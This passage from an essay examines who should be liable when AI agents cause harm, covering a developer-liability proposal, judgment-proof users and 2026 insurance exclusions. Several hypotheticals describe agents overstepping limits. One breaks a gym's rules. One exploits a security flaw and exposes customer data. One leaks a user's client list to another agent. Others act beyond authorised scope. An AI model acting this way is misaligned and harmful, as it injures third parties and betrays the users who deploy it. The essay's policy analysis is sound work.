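In the author's examples, Anthropic would be responsible for Claude even when it ran Claude on Google's hardware. Google would be responsible for Kimi, a Chinese model with open weights, if it chose to run it, and a private person would be responsible for a copy of DeepSeek on her own computer. Someone who asked Claude to commit a crime would be liable along with Anthropic, but if Claude broke the law in response to an innocuous request, only Anthropic would be liable.

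This proposal would leave out most users who know their agents may break the law, since few people run their own models. On Bird's account, Anthropic would probably be liable for the cancelled booking, and it would hardly matter that Bird had seen the agent break the gym's rules. The proposal removes users' incentive to stay ignorant, but also their incentive to use agents carefully.

The commenters had other objections:

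- Criminal liability seemed excessive. One wrote that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but that nobody should treat her as if she had bitten the victim herself. The author answered that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies would mostly face fines.
- Juries would not believe that an AI can intend anything, so a rule that depended on its intent might never make anyone liable.
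- Lawsuits would multiply. If someone's home-made deck collapsed after bad advice from the free version of ChatGPT, a jury would side with the person with the broken leg. The author replied that the company should be liable only where a person who gave the same advice would be.
- Developers would have a strong incentive to release their weights, because whoever ran the model would then carry the risk. The author thought businesses might prefer to pay Anthropic to carry it. A critic answered that Anthropic would be crazy to accept unlimited liability.

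The objections about crime and intent are good reasons to drop the criminal half of the proposal, but not the civil half. The objection about open weights is harder to answer, because if developers responded as the critic expects, liability would move from a few rich companies to a large number of users, many of whom could not pay.

### Users who cannot pay and victims who cannot find them

In *Liability regimes for AI*, Erdil (2024) says that one of the main considerations in choosing whom to hold liable is the "judgment-proof defendant", someone without enough money to pay what a court awards. Suppose a user has $10,000 and gives her agent a task with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but she can lose only what she has, so her expected loss is $100. She has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions.

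A richer user can put herself in the same position by setting up a company with no assets to run the agent. A commenter on the no-fault proposal predicted that every individual would do this. The tactic would work quite well against a rule that made only the operator liable, but less well against negligence claims, because under US law a victim can generally still sue a company's owner for her own carelessness, such as setting the task and ignoring the warnings.

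Liability also doesn't deter users who expect to escape notice. If only one victim in five traces the damage to the haulage firm's routing agent, skipping the confirmation costs the firm an expected 80 cents per route in damages instead of $4. The confirmation costs $1, so a firm interested only in money would skip it. A court could correct this by multiplying each award by five, but punitive damages generally require much worse conduct than carelessness, and the judge wouldn't know how many victims had failed to come forward.

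Some harms from agents will be very hard to detect. Li imagines two agents that exchange background information while working on a shared task, and one of them reveals which clients its user is working for. The clients might never find out. He notes that even after a known incident, it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did, because the records are sparse and the same instruction can produce different behaviour next time. Compulsory logs would help, but a user who runs an open-weight model at home can turn them off.

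### What insurers cover

Insurance could pay victims when users cannot. It could also encourage care, if insurers charged less to firms that required approvals and kept logs. Until recently, ordinary commercial policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it, an arrangement known as "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk business that drafts the standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

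| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. Most current agents fit that definition. If a café's agent tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts and she ends up in hospital, the café would probably have to pay the claim itself under the first form but not under the second. The cyclist is in a better position because the haulage firm's motor insurance would normally cover her claim.

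It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these forms. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but the Verisk executive who helped write them did not know how many had gone ahead. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% would use them immediately, though Testudo sells cover to fill the gap. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion of AI for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and fiduciaries. Professional policies often pay for financial losses, so this exclusion could apply to many of the mistakes agents make. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that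 broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Agents are difficult for them because most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data. This involves no attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss.

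Life Insurance International reports that the Financial Times saw draft insurance terms that would limit payouts for certain AI losses to roughly 10% of a policy's value. Beazley said its draft was not in any active policy, and QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

Other insurers now sell separate AI policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums starting at a few hundred dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, launched in November, best fits a knowing user. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it covers an agent that exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that no state fund will pay claims if the insurer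 fails. Most companies have not bought an AI policy, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

These policies probably don't make users much more careful yet. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and a single fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices. An insurer that cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one will charge them similar premiums, so the careful firm saves little by paying a dispatcher to confirm its routes.

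Knowing users may also lack insurance, because standard general liability policies exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. These policies still cover ordinary carelessness, but they may not cover a firm that was practically certain its agent would hurt someone. A firm can also lose its cover if it conceals earlier incidents when it applies for a policy.

Small firms are the most exposed. A large company has brokers and lawyers who can negotiate to remove an exclusion or buy a second policy, while a café may discover the exclusion only when its insurer refuses to pay. A large claim could then ruin the café and still leave the customer uncompensated for most of her loss. Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Legislators could require users to insure their agents, as they require drivers to insure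 their cars, but small firms would then have to buy coverage that insurers do not yet know how to price.
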